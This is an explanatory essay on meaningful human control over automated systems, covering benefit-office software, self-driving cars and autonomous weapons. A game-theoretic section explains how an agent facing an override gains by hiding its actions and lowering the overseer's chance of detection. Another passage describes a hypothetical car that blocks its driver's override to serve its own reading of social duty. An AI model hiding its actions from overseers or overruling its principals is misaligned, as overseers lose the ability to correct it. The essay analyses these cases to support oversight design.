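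"If the software went wrong" covers many possible events. A server might fail, a programmer might mistype a rule, or the software might match a claimant to a stranger. Mara might stop some of these and miss others, and she might catch the same kind of fault one day and miss it the next. Ordinary dispositions are similar, since a fragile glass might survive a blow. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* (2016) calls a disposition "minkish" if a thing has it even though it might not show it when the stimulus comes. Hájek argues that such familiar cases refute both the simple analysis and Lewis's.

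David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose instead that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the possible stimulus cases. The suitable proportion varies with context, so, as Whittle notes, a thing may count as fragile in a china shop but not on a building site. This suits overrides, since a benefit office can tolerate more missed faults than a nuclear plant. But the proportion can mislead. A brick with one weak spot isn't fragile, because it would survive nearly every blow, yet it will shatter if someone hits that spot. An operator who would catch every fault except a server failure has the same kind of weak spot, and server failures may be the most likely fault. Clarke adds that there may be infinitely many cases of each kind, which leaves no obvious way to measure the proportion. An office would have to weight the faults by how likely and how harmful they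 are.

Dispositions also matter because an office's setup can change, and knowing what makes a conditional true shows which changes would make it false. The automatic check keeps the conditional true today, but next month's update might remove that check, and only someone who knew that Mara's button was dead would see the danger.

Safety therefore requires that the refusals would stop across the range of likely faults, for reasons that will last, and not just for one fault on one day. That is close to a disposition, though it belongs to the whole arrangement of people and equipment and not necessarily to the operator. Whittle discusses a similar case of Alexander Bird's, a pile of uranium with a mechanism that lowers boron rods into it if the radiation reaches a critical point. The pile alone is disposed to chain-react, but the pile with its rods lowered is not, and people living nearby need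 only the second fact. An office that tells families a human being is in control also claims that the operator's noticing and acting would help stop the refusals. If the operator's button were dead but a good automatic check worked, the office could be safe and that claim still false.

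## Do the tracking and tracing conditions require anyone to intervene?

Even if Mara's hold button doesn't work, somebody else might be in control of the claims software. Programmers wrote the automatic check that would halt it, and a manager decided that a sudden rise in refusals was reason to halt it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their account of meaningful human control for arrangements like this, in which many people and machines produce a result together and the person nearest to it may do nothing.

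The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Critics feared a responsibility gap, in which a machine does something terrible and no person can fairly be held responsible. Many governments agreed that humans should stay in control, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, neither of which mentions intervention. A system's behaviour must vary with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts (tracking), and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

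### From one mind to a whole system

Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements for guidance control, responsiveness to reasons and ownership, concern a process inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers who hold that human decision-making can extend into tools and surroundings. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone's software is part of the process that leads to the attack, and the two requirements can be applied to that whole process. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes tracking, and ownership becomes tracing.

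The extended account treats Mara, her hold button, the software and the office's rules as parts of one process, rather than treating the button as the human part of the office and the software as the thing it controls. Mara's stepping in would be only one of the ways that process could respond to a good reason.

### Tracking and Nozick's conditionals

The tracking condition is adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the theory with a tennis fan watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. The fan goes to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving at match point, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Federer then wins the real match too. The fan's belief is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge, because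 the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore requires that a person would not believe the thing if it were false and would believe it if it were true.

A weapon system that looks for children near a target must meet the same test. It must report children if they are there and not report them if they aren't. It must also track the commander's reasons, so that if the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack, the system's behaviour changes accordingly.

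Good results don't show that a system is tracking the right thing. In another of their examples, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Benefit decisions could likewise be correct for a year only because no claimant in that time shared a name with a stranger.

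This helps explain why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system must be responsive to human moral reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Someone has to be able to show how it would behave in cases that haven't come up. Both authors accept that no system will respond perfectly and that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. The wording seems too strong as a definition of control, since Mara wouldn't lose control of anything just because nobody had tested her. It makes better sense as a demand on designers and on anyone who asks the public to rely on a system, and the two authors present their conditions as design requirements.

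### What tracing asks of a person

In philosophy, "tracing" means following responsibility for an outcome back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because they decided to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to systems that involve many people. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold that person to account for those effects.

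It matters that the same person has both kinds of understanding. Suppose programmers know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together, the two groups know everything they need to know, but there is still a responsibility gap.

Operators also have duties before anything goes wrong. A pilot whose collision-avoidance system takes over in an emergency should have checked beforehand, or had others check, that the cockpit would let them do what they ought to do. Designers should make such checks possible. If Jonas's hold button hasn't worked for months, tracing leads to whoever should have tested it.

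Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is supposed to do more than find someone to blame: it should also ensure that there are always people "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent bad outcomes. But the condition as worded doesn't guarantee this. A designer who fully understood the system but retired ten years ago would satisfy it. So would an operator who knew all the software's faults and knew she would be blamed for them, but had no working override button. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) partly repair this in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* by also counting the controller's practical skill and physical capacity for the task.

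### Control from a distance

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders can keep enough control by following proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without directly controlling anything, and without being near the event in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A rule that requires generals to know certain things doesn't mean that they know them, and a general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off at once.

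A system can therefore satisfy both conditions without anyone ever using an override. Suppose the claims software reliably detects when an income record belongs to someone other than the claimant, and its chief designer knows its limits and accepts responsibility for its refusals. The office could then be under meaningful human control even if Mara spent the year on other work.

A person in the loop may therefore satisfy neither condition. If Jonas had to approve every decision and did so by pressing a key whenever a light came on, the refusals would go out whether or not the income figures fitted, so his approval would add nothing to tracking. If he also did not know what the software tends to get wrong, tracing could not lead to him either, even though he had acted thousands of times.

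### Near and distant reasons

If the software may track a designer's reasons instead of Mara's, somebody has to decide whose reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what a system does. Simple intentions, such as braking or steering right, are at the near end. Plans, such as getting home safely, are further away, and a society's norms and values, often expressed in traffic law, are further still. Only the order matters, so someone on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars has a near reason for each turn, even though the signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive.

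They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry. The car responded very well to near reasons, and would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But it did not respond to the driver's more distant reason, which was to arrive alive. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry, and it was not designed to slow down and pull over when a driver had ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel. A car can therefore have a working override and still fail the tracking condition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control, provided that the automation responds to the right reasons.

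They also sketch a rule for resolving conflicts, in which the car follows the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In one of their stories, John comes across a wreck on his way home and tries to drive past. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help. The car is tracking society's duty to rescue, so it may be under meaningful human control even as it blocks its driver's override. They say they aren't campaigning for such cars. Still, the story shows how far this notion of control is from that of the AI Act, which requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it.

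### Two kinds of reason

Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly thinks it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. The intentions and plans on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons because the theory behind it does. A drug addict responds to her motivating reasons but lacks the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping.

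The choice matters in practice. If a benefits manager wrongly believes that people who move house often are cheats, software that refuses them tracks the manager's motivating reasons but ignores the facts about who is entitled to help. Veluwenkamp's reading rightly counts this as a failure. But it has trouble with a case from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows cannot comply with the laws of war. They say the commander controls the weapon, which seems right even though the good reasons all count against the attack. Perhaps motivating reasons matter for whether someone controls a system, and normative reasons for whether it is safe to let them control it.

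Veluwenkamp's second objection is that tracking may not establish whose control a system is under. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone. If a refusal would leave a family hungry, that is a reason against it for Mara, the programmer and the minister alike. Software that responds to this reason is therefore not responding to any one of them in particular, so tracking cannot establish which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp suggests that defenders of the account could deny that reasons are shared in this way, return to motivating reasons with a new justification, or let tracing alone determine responsibility. He prefers the last option. Responsibility would then depend on a condition that, as originally worded, requires only understanding and not any power to change the outcome.

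### Is a live operator still necessary?

In principle, the conditions don't require anyone to intervene. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that they can preserve accountability even when no human operator has any operational control, meaning direct handling of the vehicle. Their own method of scoring tracing doesn't fit this claim well. It rates the people involved on four aspects: operational control, involvement, ability to understand and use the system, and awareness of moral responsibility. Each aspect gets the best score anyone achieves, but a low score on one aspect caps the scores on all later ones. Read literally, this means a driverless taxi with no remote operator would score badly however well its makers understood it. The best scores can also come from different people, so a programmer who understands the car and a driver who feels responsible for it could together earn full marks,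 even though tracing was meant to rule out this separation of understanding from responsibility.

Whether a system needs a live operator depends on what the rest of the system can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the weapons of 2018 could not tell civilians from fighters well enough to attack unsupervised on a chaotic battlefield. Where a machine cannot respond to an important reason, a person has to, unless designers can prevent the situations in which that reason matters. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might be acceptable in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Asaro's demand for a human decision on each attack would still apply if the machines improved, and the law contains similar requirements.

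If a system does depend on a live operator, the operator has to be able to do the job. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports a workshop of 11 experts from research, industry and government, who agreed that drivers' control is often not meaningful at levels 2 and 3 of the standard scale of driving automation. At level 2, the driver must supervise constantly, and at level 3, the driver must take over when prompted. The experts said that drivers misunderstood what their cars could do and sometimes did not know which mode they were in, and that it was unrealistic to expect drivers to step in at level 3. They wanted more backup for human failure, repeated assessment of drivers, and safety certificates that take account of software updates. These are the opinions of a small group, not measurements, but drivers' own accounts are consistent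 with them.

In the doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) analyses interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Drivers tended to be tense and ready with Full Self-Driving, which they trusted less, and relaxed with Autopilot on the motorway. Some put weights on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. Drivers generally accepted that they would be responsible for a crash. They had the moral awareness that tracing requires, but they were less ready to intervene when the car seemed safer. Suryana concludes that the two systems do not fully satisfy either the tracking or the tracing condition. One of the propositions accompanying the thesis is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive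 the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is true, automation that works well will make the operators it relies on feel less responsible.

The thesis also tests whether driving data can reveal meaningful control. In a simulator, drivers either shared the steering with the car continuously or traded control with it. Drivers who shared the steering felt more in control and reacted faster, but felt no more responsible. Across the whole experiment, though, slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Suryana concludes that data on steering and reactions can help to show tracking in particular events, but that behaviour alone is not enough to infer tracing. Most participants were students or academics, so the pattern may differ among experienced users. Even so, the results suggest that asking operators whether they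 feel in control is not a sufficient test.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel, but the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

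The system should have slowed down for a person in the road, and it had several ways to do so. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the crash, reports that the software kept resetting its record of her movements, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. When it finally determined that a collision was imminent, it did not brake, because Uber had designed it to rely on the operator for emergency braking. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Streetsblog USA reports that the company said these were incompatible with its system at the time. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before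 it.

The tracking condition was therefore not met, although the car had a working override. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Tracking had already failed before Herzberg stepped into the road. The car was on its second loop of the test route and the operator had been distracted throughout the trip, so anyone who had crossed in the same way a few minutes earlier would have been in much the same danger.

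Tracing is harder to judge. The investigators ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors, so she probably understood her job. People at Uber knew that the car would not brake hard in an emergency. But the "system" in this theory includes the operator, and the NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of operators becoming complacent with automation or done enough to address it. Fortune (2019) reports that the testing unit had no formal safety plan and had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash. Perhaps nobody understood what the car and operator could and couldn't do together.

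However, somebody was surely in a position to understand the danger. A camera inside the car filmed the operator, and a manager who watched such recordings could have seen how much attention operators paid to the road. Under the original wording of the tracing condition, being in a position to understand is enough, so Uber's managers may well satisfy it. That is the right result when deciding who should answer for the death, since managers shouldn't escape responsibility by not watching. But it doesn't help prevent a death, because only a manager who actually understood the danger would have had a reason to act.

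Operators in such arrangements can become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for something they had little real power to control, which protects the company and the technology. The NTSB does not assign blame, but its statement of probable cause could easily be read as a verdict on the operator, because it begins with her failure to watch the road and lists Uber's failings as contributing factors.

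She is an imperfect example, because her brakes worked, she had several seconds, and nobody made her look at the phone. An operator who relied on the car's alert would be a better one, since according to *Blind Spot* the alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact. But the NTSB calls her kind of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber had removed nearly everything that might have compensated for it. She was responsible for not watching, but Uber was responsible for a design in which one person's inattention could be enough to kill someone. Blaming her alone would leave that design flaw in place for the next operator.

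Uber later changed the software and made the Volvo's automatic braking available while the car drove itself. Fortune reports that Uber told investigators the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, the revised car would have responded to her without the operator looking up.

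## Does an unused power still shape what happens?

An operator can protect people without intervening if others adjust to what she would do. If the developers of the claims software remove a kind of refusal because they expect Mara to hold it, her log will show no interventions, but some families will receive housing support because she could have intervened.

### Anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this effect in a 1937 book and named it the rule of anticipated reactions. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, take the rule to mean that people comply based on how they expect someone to use power, not on how that person actually uses it. The developers might expect trouble from Mara because she once held a refusal, because a colleague warned them about her, or because other caseworkers have been strict. Samuel and Zelditch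 suggest that as such expectations settle, power grows stronger while open demands, threats and penalties become rarer. They present this as an intuition that a theory of power should explain, not as a finding.

Anticipation can also keep an issue from ever coming up for decision. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes school administrators in a small American town who had serious grievances but never raised them. They expected to lose because they knew the town's rural values, its habit of deciding everything unanimously and the kind of people who led it.

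Bachrach and Baratz argue that researchers can observe unspoken grievances and the customs that discourage people from raising them, even if nobody can observe a decision that was never taken. This is reasonable, but it requires talking to people as well as reading minutes. An auditor who wanted to know whether Mara had influenced the software would likewise have to ask the developers what they had left out, and why.

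### The exercise fallacy

Some political scientists preferred to study only what people did. Robert Dahl, who studied New Haven in the 1950s, recorded who proposed the policies the city adopted and who blocked other people's proposals. He counted the people with the largest share of successes as the most influential, so by his method Mara had no influence.

In *Power*, Lukes (2005) calls equating power with its use the "exercise fallacy". He had made a similar mistake in the first edition (1974), where he defined power by saying that A exercises it over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. In the second edition, he corrects this and describes power as a capacity that "may never be, and never need to be, exercised".

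The correction matters because a list of past actions doesn't answer the questions people have in mind when they ask who has power. Lukes draws on Peter Morriss, who distinguishes practical, moral and evaluative uses of the idea. In practice, people need to know what others could do for them or to them. In moral argument, a person can escape blame by showing that they lacked the power to prevent something. When evaluating a society, people ask whether its members can meet their own needs and are free from the power of others.

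The opposite mistake, which Lukes calls the "vehicle fallacy", is to equate power with the means of exercising it, such as money or weapons. The United States had far more weapons than its opponents in Vietnam but could not get its way. In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, Baldwin argues that the means of power have no fixed value, so anyone who claims that a country is powerful should specify over whom and in what matters. Nuclear weapons may deter an attack, but a candidate for mayor who threatened voters with them would lose. An auditor risks the exercise fallacy by looking only at Mara's log and the vehicle fallacy by looking only at her button.

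### A model of an override that nobody uses

A simple model shows how much an unused override can affect the outcome. Possible outcomes range from 0 to 10. The overseer wants 0, and the agent, who moves first, wants 10. The overseer sees the agent's choice and can restore 0, but doing so leaves her worse off by c, measured in the same units.

If the agent chooses an outcome x, the overseer loses x by letting it stand and c by overriding it, so she overrides only if x is greater than c. An agent who knows this picks the smaller of 10 and c, because if he went past c, she would return the outcome to 0.

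If c is 3, the outcome is 3. If c is 20, the outcome is 10, because overriding would be worse for the overseer than accepting even the worst result. The overseer never overrides in either case, so the two logs are identical. But the threat of an override moved the outcome by seven points in the first case and had no effect in the second.

In a benefit office, c might include the time a hold takes, the report Mara has to write afterwards and her manager's displeasure. If the office cut c from 6 to 3, the outcome would also move from 6 to 3, with no holds in the log.

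The model assumes that the overseer sees everything. Suppose instead that she notices what the agent has done only with probability p, and that c is 3. The agent can settle for 3 or try for 10 and hope that she misses it. Trying for 10 averages 10 × (1 − p), which is more than 3 if p is below 0.7, so an agent who cares only about the average will then take the risk. An overseer who notices half the time will override half the time and suffer the worst outcome the other half. One who notices eight times in ten will never override, because the agent will settle for 3. So as detection improves, overrides become more common until p reaches 0.7, and then they stop.

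### Congress and the presidential veto

Political scientists have had a similar argument about the US Congress, which rarely punishes the agencies it oversees. Some took this as a sign that Congress had lost control of them. In the 1980s, Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued that sanctions would also be rare if agencies knew what Congress would punish and avoided it. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that Congress need not monitor the agencies itself if the people they affect can alert it to problems.

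Counting sanctions can't settle this dispute, because in the model an override that costs 3 leaves the same record as one that costs 20. A more informative test would be whether an agency changes course when the committee overseeing it changes its mind, without any new law or penalty. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, since the agency and the committee might both be following public opinion, or a new president might have replaced the agency's head. The equivalent test in the benefit office would be whether the software's decisions changed after the developers learned that someone with different standards had taken over Mara's job.

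The president's veto can work the same way, since Congress may trim a bill to avoid a veto. But the president can also anticipate what Congress will do. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like. Congress passes them all, but this hardly shows that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, if the developers grant every change Mara asks for, she may have learned to ask only for changes they would accept.

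Presidents do veto bills, which would never happen in the simplest version of the model. One explanation is that Congress misjudges what the president will accept. Charles Cameron's models of veto bargaining include this uncertainty. Members of Congress may also want a veto so they can blame the president for it. A veto is therefore evidence that the president was willing to act, but it may also mean the threat of a veto failed to change the bill.

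### Power or luck

Someone who gets what they want without acting may have no power. Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man stops only because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. He would have stopped even if the sentry had been unarmed, so the gun gave the sentry no power over him.

*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses how Brian Barry and Keith Dowding separate power from luck. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. People have more power the more opposition they could overcome. Dowding adds that when other people's preferences change, a person's luck changes but their power stays the same.

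The override model shows the difference if the agent sometimes wants 2 instead of 10. The four cases have the following outcomes, and the overseer does not override in any of them.

| | Override costs 3 | Override costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wants 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Agent wants 2 | 2 | 2 |

An overseer who would lose 20 by using her override does well as long as the agent happens to want 2. She even does better than an overseer who would lose little by overriding but faces a hostile agent. But her good result depends entirely on what the agent wants, whereas the second overseer is guaranteed an outcome no worse than 3. If a supplier replaced the claims software with a version that had different aims, the first overseer could suddenly do worse.

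Dowding argues that luck can be systematic, and that capitalists often get what they want without acting because of how society is organised. To find out whether they are also powerful, he would ask what happens when someone challenges their interests, since only the powerful can respond. Lukes and Haglund object that businesses constrain politicians simply by operating, because a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on what businesses do. They also deny that chance alone could explain why outcomes systematically match the same people's interests, and argue that political choices and unequal power help to maintain the match.

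An operator's good luck may similarly come from something she did earlier. If Mara helped write the software's rules two years ago, its good decisions are partly her doing, even if her hold button no longer works. But she could not respond to a new fault. Dowding's test is the right one for a safeguard, whether or not it works as an account of capitalism, because the office needs to know what will happen when the software stops doing what Mara wants.

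### Virtual control

An override can also matter when nobody anticipates it. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the term "virtual control" for a standby influence that acts only if things go wrong. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, compares it to posts on either side of a ball rolling in a straight line. The ball never touches the posts, so they don't explain why it rolls straight, but they do explain why its path is resilient, because they would bring the ball back if something knocked it off course.

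Pettit developed the idea to explain the role of self-interest. He suggests that people usually act out of habit, friendship or politeness, without considering their own advantage. If such behaviour is about to seriously harm their interests, "alarm bells" ring and they start to consider what they could lose. Mara is like this if she lets the software run until a figure looks wrong. Whether the bells would ring is an empirical question, and Pettit accepts this in the case of self-interest. It seems they would not ring for Jonas.

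Virtual control and anticipation differ in what would happen if the standby influence were removed. If someone removed the posts on a calm day, the ball would roll on as before. If Mara left after the developers had adapted the software to her, they might bring back the refusals that she used to hold. Her presence made the year's good results more secure if her control was only virtual, but it helped to produce them if the developers had adapted to her.

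It can be hard to tell whether a power is on standby or already active. Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, argues that self-interest seems to be active from the start in Pettit's examples. In one, a golfer reconsiders a club membership when the fees go up. But people often compare fees before they join, so self-interest may have guided the golfer all along. Likewise, an operator who seems to be on standby may already have been shaping the system through comments in meetings or complaints to the supplier, which never appear in the intervention log.

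### Domination without interference

A power that changes no outcome may still change the position of the people subject to it. Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, people can go through only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this domination and holds that people are free only if nobody has such power over their choices.

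If Mara can hold any payment for whatever reason she likes, the families depend on her goodwill even if she never holds one. The power that protects them from the software's mistakes also gives her power over them. The office could reduce this dependence by limiting the grounds on which she may hold a payment and giving families a quick appeal, but it would have to avoid making justified holds too difficult.

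In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) objects that if domination requires only the power to interfere, nobody can be free of it. People need a state to protect them from one another, and they must be able to resist that state if it turns on them. But people who can join forces against a state can also join forces against any individual. Simpson imagines three kind masters who have no plans to interfere with their slave, though any two of them together could overpower the slave. Pettit says that a single kind master dominates a slave, so Simpson argues that these three must as well, because only their goodwill holds them back. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, because they also live among people who could gang up on them.

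Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who could form a team don't yet have a team's abilities. In their example, a woman jogs past the homes of many people, any two of whom could attack her if they teamed up. Two people who wanted to do this still couldn't until each knew what the other wanted and they had a shared plan, such as where to meet. Citizens of a healthy democracy may have a real ability to resist their government, even if they rarely use it, because protesters know that many others would back them, but citizens have no such understanding about attacking a neighbour.

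The reply is more convincing for the jogger than for the three masters, who could easily agree on a plan. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters, but say that they do not dominate him until they have the means to act together.

The distinction is more useful for judging an override that needs several people. Suppose Mara and the head of IT must act together to shut down the claims software. If both would be willing but neither knows how to reach the other at night, the office has no night-time override, though the two of them could create one by making arrangements in advance.

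### What the agent must know, expect and care about

Before it is used, an override influences an agent only through what the agent expects. Bachrach and Baratz set four conditions for a threat to give someone power. The person threatened must understand what the other wants, regard the penalty as a loss, care more about that loss than about what they would give up by complying, and believe that the threat is serious. For example, a sentry has no power over an intruder who can't hear his order. An overseer's agent must know what she wants and care about her response, and it must also expect her to notice if it does something else.

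An override can influence developers even if it doesn't work. If Mara's button has been broken for months but the developers believe it works, they may go on adapting the software to her. They won't do so if they have never heard of her, even if the button works. Developers' anticipation of an operator's wishes is therefore poor evidence that the operator could stop anything. It may also produce results the operator doesn't want. Bachrach and Baratz point out that people sometimes comply grudgingly with wishes they have misread. The developers might remove a whole category of refusals when Mara objected only to one badly written letter.

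In these examples, the developers anticipate Mara's reactions. Software with fixed rules issues the same refusals whoever is watching, so it meets the three conditions only if someone designs or trains it to. Developers could use Mara's past holds as training data, or give an AI agent a description of what she would stop. But her holds contain no information about faults she missed, and Jonas's empty log would give them no corrections to use.

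An agent that meets the conditions can avoid an override either by staying within what the overseer will accept or by making its actions harder to notice. In the model with a cost of 3, an agent that could reduce the overseer's chance of noticing from 80% to 50% would do better to hide its actions and try for 10. Anticipation protects people from such an agent only if its designers keep it from weakening detection or train it not to want the bad outcome.

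## Must a person judge each case, or is readiness to step in enough?

Developers who adapt their software to Mara can protect families only from mistakes they expect her to catch. The office could instead require per-decision judgment, meaning that a person must assess each case before the system's output takes effect. Mara would then read every claim before the letter goes out. Her present job requires only standing readiness, meaning that she must be able to step in at any time but need not assess each case.

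The best argument for judging each case is that it doesn't depend on an alarm to flag the problem. A wrong refusal usually looks like a right one until someone compares it with the file. If Mara opens every file, she can notice the stranger's income record herself, and each family gets a decision that somebody has considered. The best argument for readiness to step in is that people who must approve everything lose attention and start to approve by habit, like the paid testers who let most of the dangerous commands through in Anthropic's experiment. An operator who looks hard at a few odd cases may catch more than one who glances at all of them.

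### Weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets by matching sensor readings to a general profile, such as the radar signature of a type of warship. The user doesn't know which object will set it off, or exactly when and where. Like Asaro, the British campaign group Article 36 wants a human decision close in time to each attack. Such weapons rule that out almost by definition. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the group also supported draft treaty wording that would have counted a weapon as autonomous if it needed only "nominal human input after activation". Without such wording, a manufacturer could add a button for a soldier to press by reflex and say the weapon wasn't autonomous.

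Roorda holds that proper targeting procedures before launch can be enough, and ordinary military practice supports this view. A crew that fires a cruise missile may have no further say in what it hits, yet nobody doubts that people decided on the attack. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues instead that human input in earlier phases cannot replace control while the weapon is in use, so weapons may have to operate at human speed. The missile's crew knew the target, but with an autonomous weapon, the value of a decision made before launch depends on what could change before the strike.

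The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that the law of war requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon selects its targets after activation, so its user must make that judgment when activating it. The judgment must cover every strike the weapon might make, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and period of operation.

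Nobody can do this unless very little is likely to change. An enemy submarine remains a military target, and its signature differs from a merchant ship's. But a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they are using it, and fleeing civilians may be driving similar ones. People are even harder to judge, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to aim it may look alike to a sensor. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and any whose effects users cannot predict. The treaty would allow the rest to be used only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians.

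The ICRC accepts Roorda's principle that judgment can come before launch, but under much tighter conditions, and it also requires someone to remain ready to intervene. If attackers learn that a target isn't military, or that civilians would suffer excessive harm, they must do whatever they feasibly can to cancel or suspend the attack. The ICRC argues that instructions given beforehand cannot satisfy this duty by themselves. An attacker may have to choose a slower weapon because it leaves time for a person to intervene. Almost all autonomous weapons now in use, apart from mines, have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

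The ICRC (2019) called supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements". In its 2025 paper, it asks for them "to the maximum extent feasible" and otherwise accepts a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or neutralise itself. This is a real concession, because a self-destruct timer limits how long a weapon can do harm but can't recognise a surrender.

US policy leaves more open. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that designs allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a judgment about each target. Depending on the weapon, the appropriate level might be approval of every shot, a supervisor with a stop button, or a commander's decision before launch. This flexibility makes sense for a ship's gun that has seconds to hit an incoming missile, but it also makes it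 hard to prove that any particular arrangement falls short of the requirement.

States have been discussing common rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their expert group's December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed several measures, including that states ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or deactivate itself. A weapon that could deactivate itself would therefore have met this measure even if nobody could stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the draft did not clearly ban systems that inherently lack human control.

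The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. At the meeting that followed, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained of important deletions and of last-minute changes by a few delegations. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be binding, as The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports. No treaty yet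 settles whether, for autonomous weapons in general, a person must judge each case or only be ready to step in.

### Loans and benefits

European law comes closer to requiring a person to judge each case when an automated decision matters greatly to someone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of housing support would surely count. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or has the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

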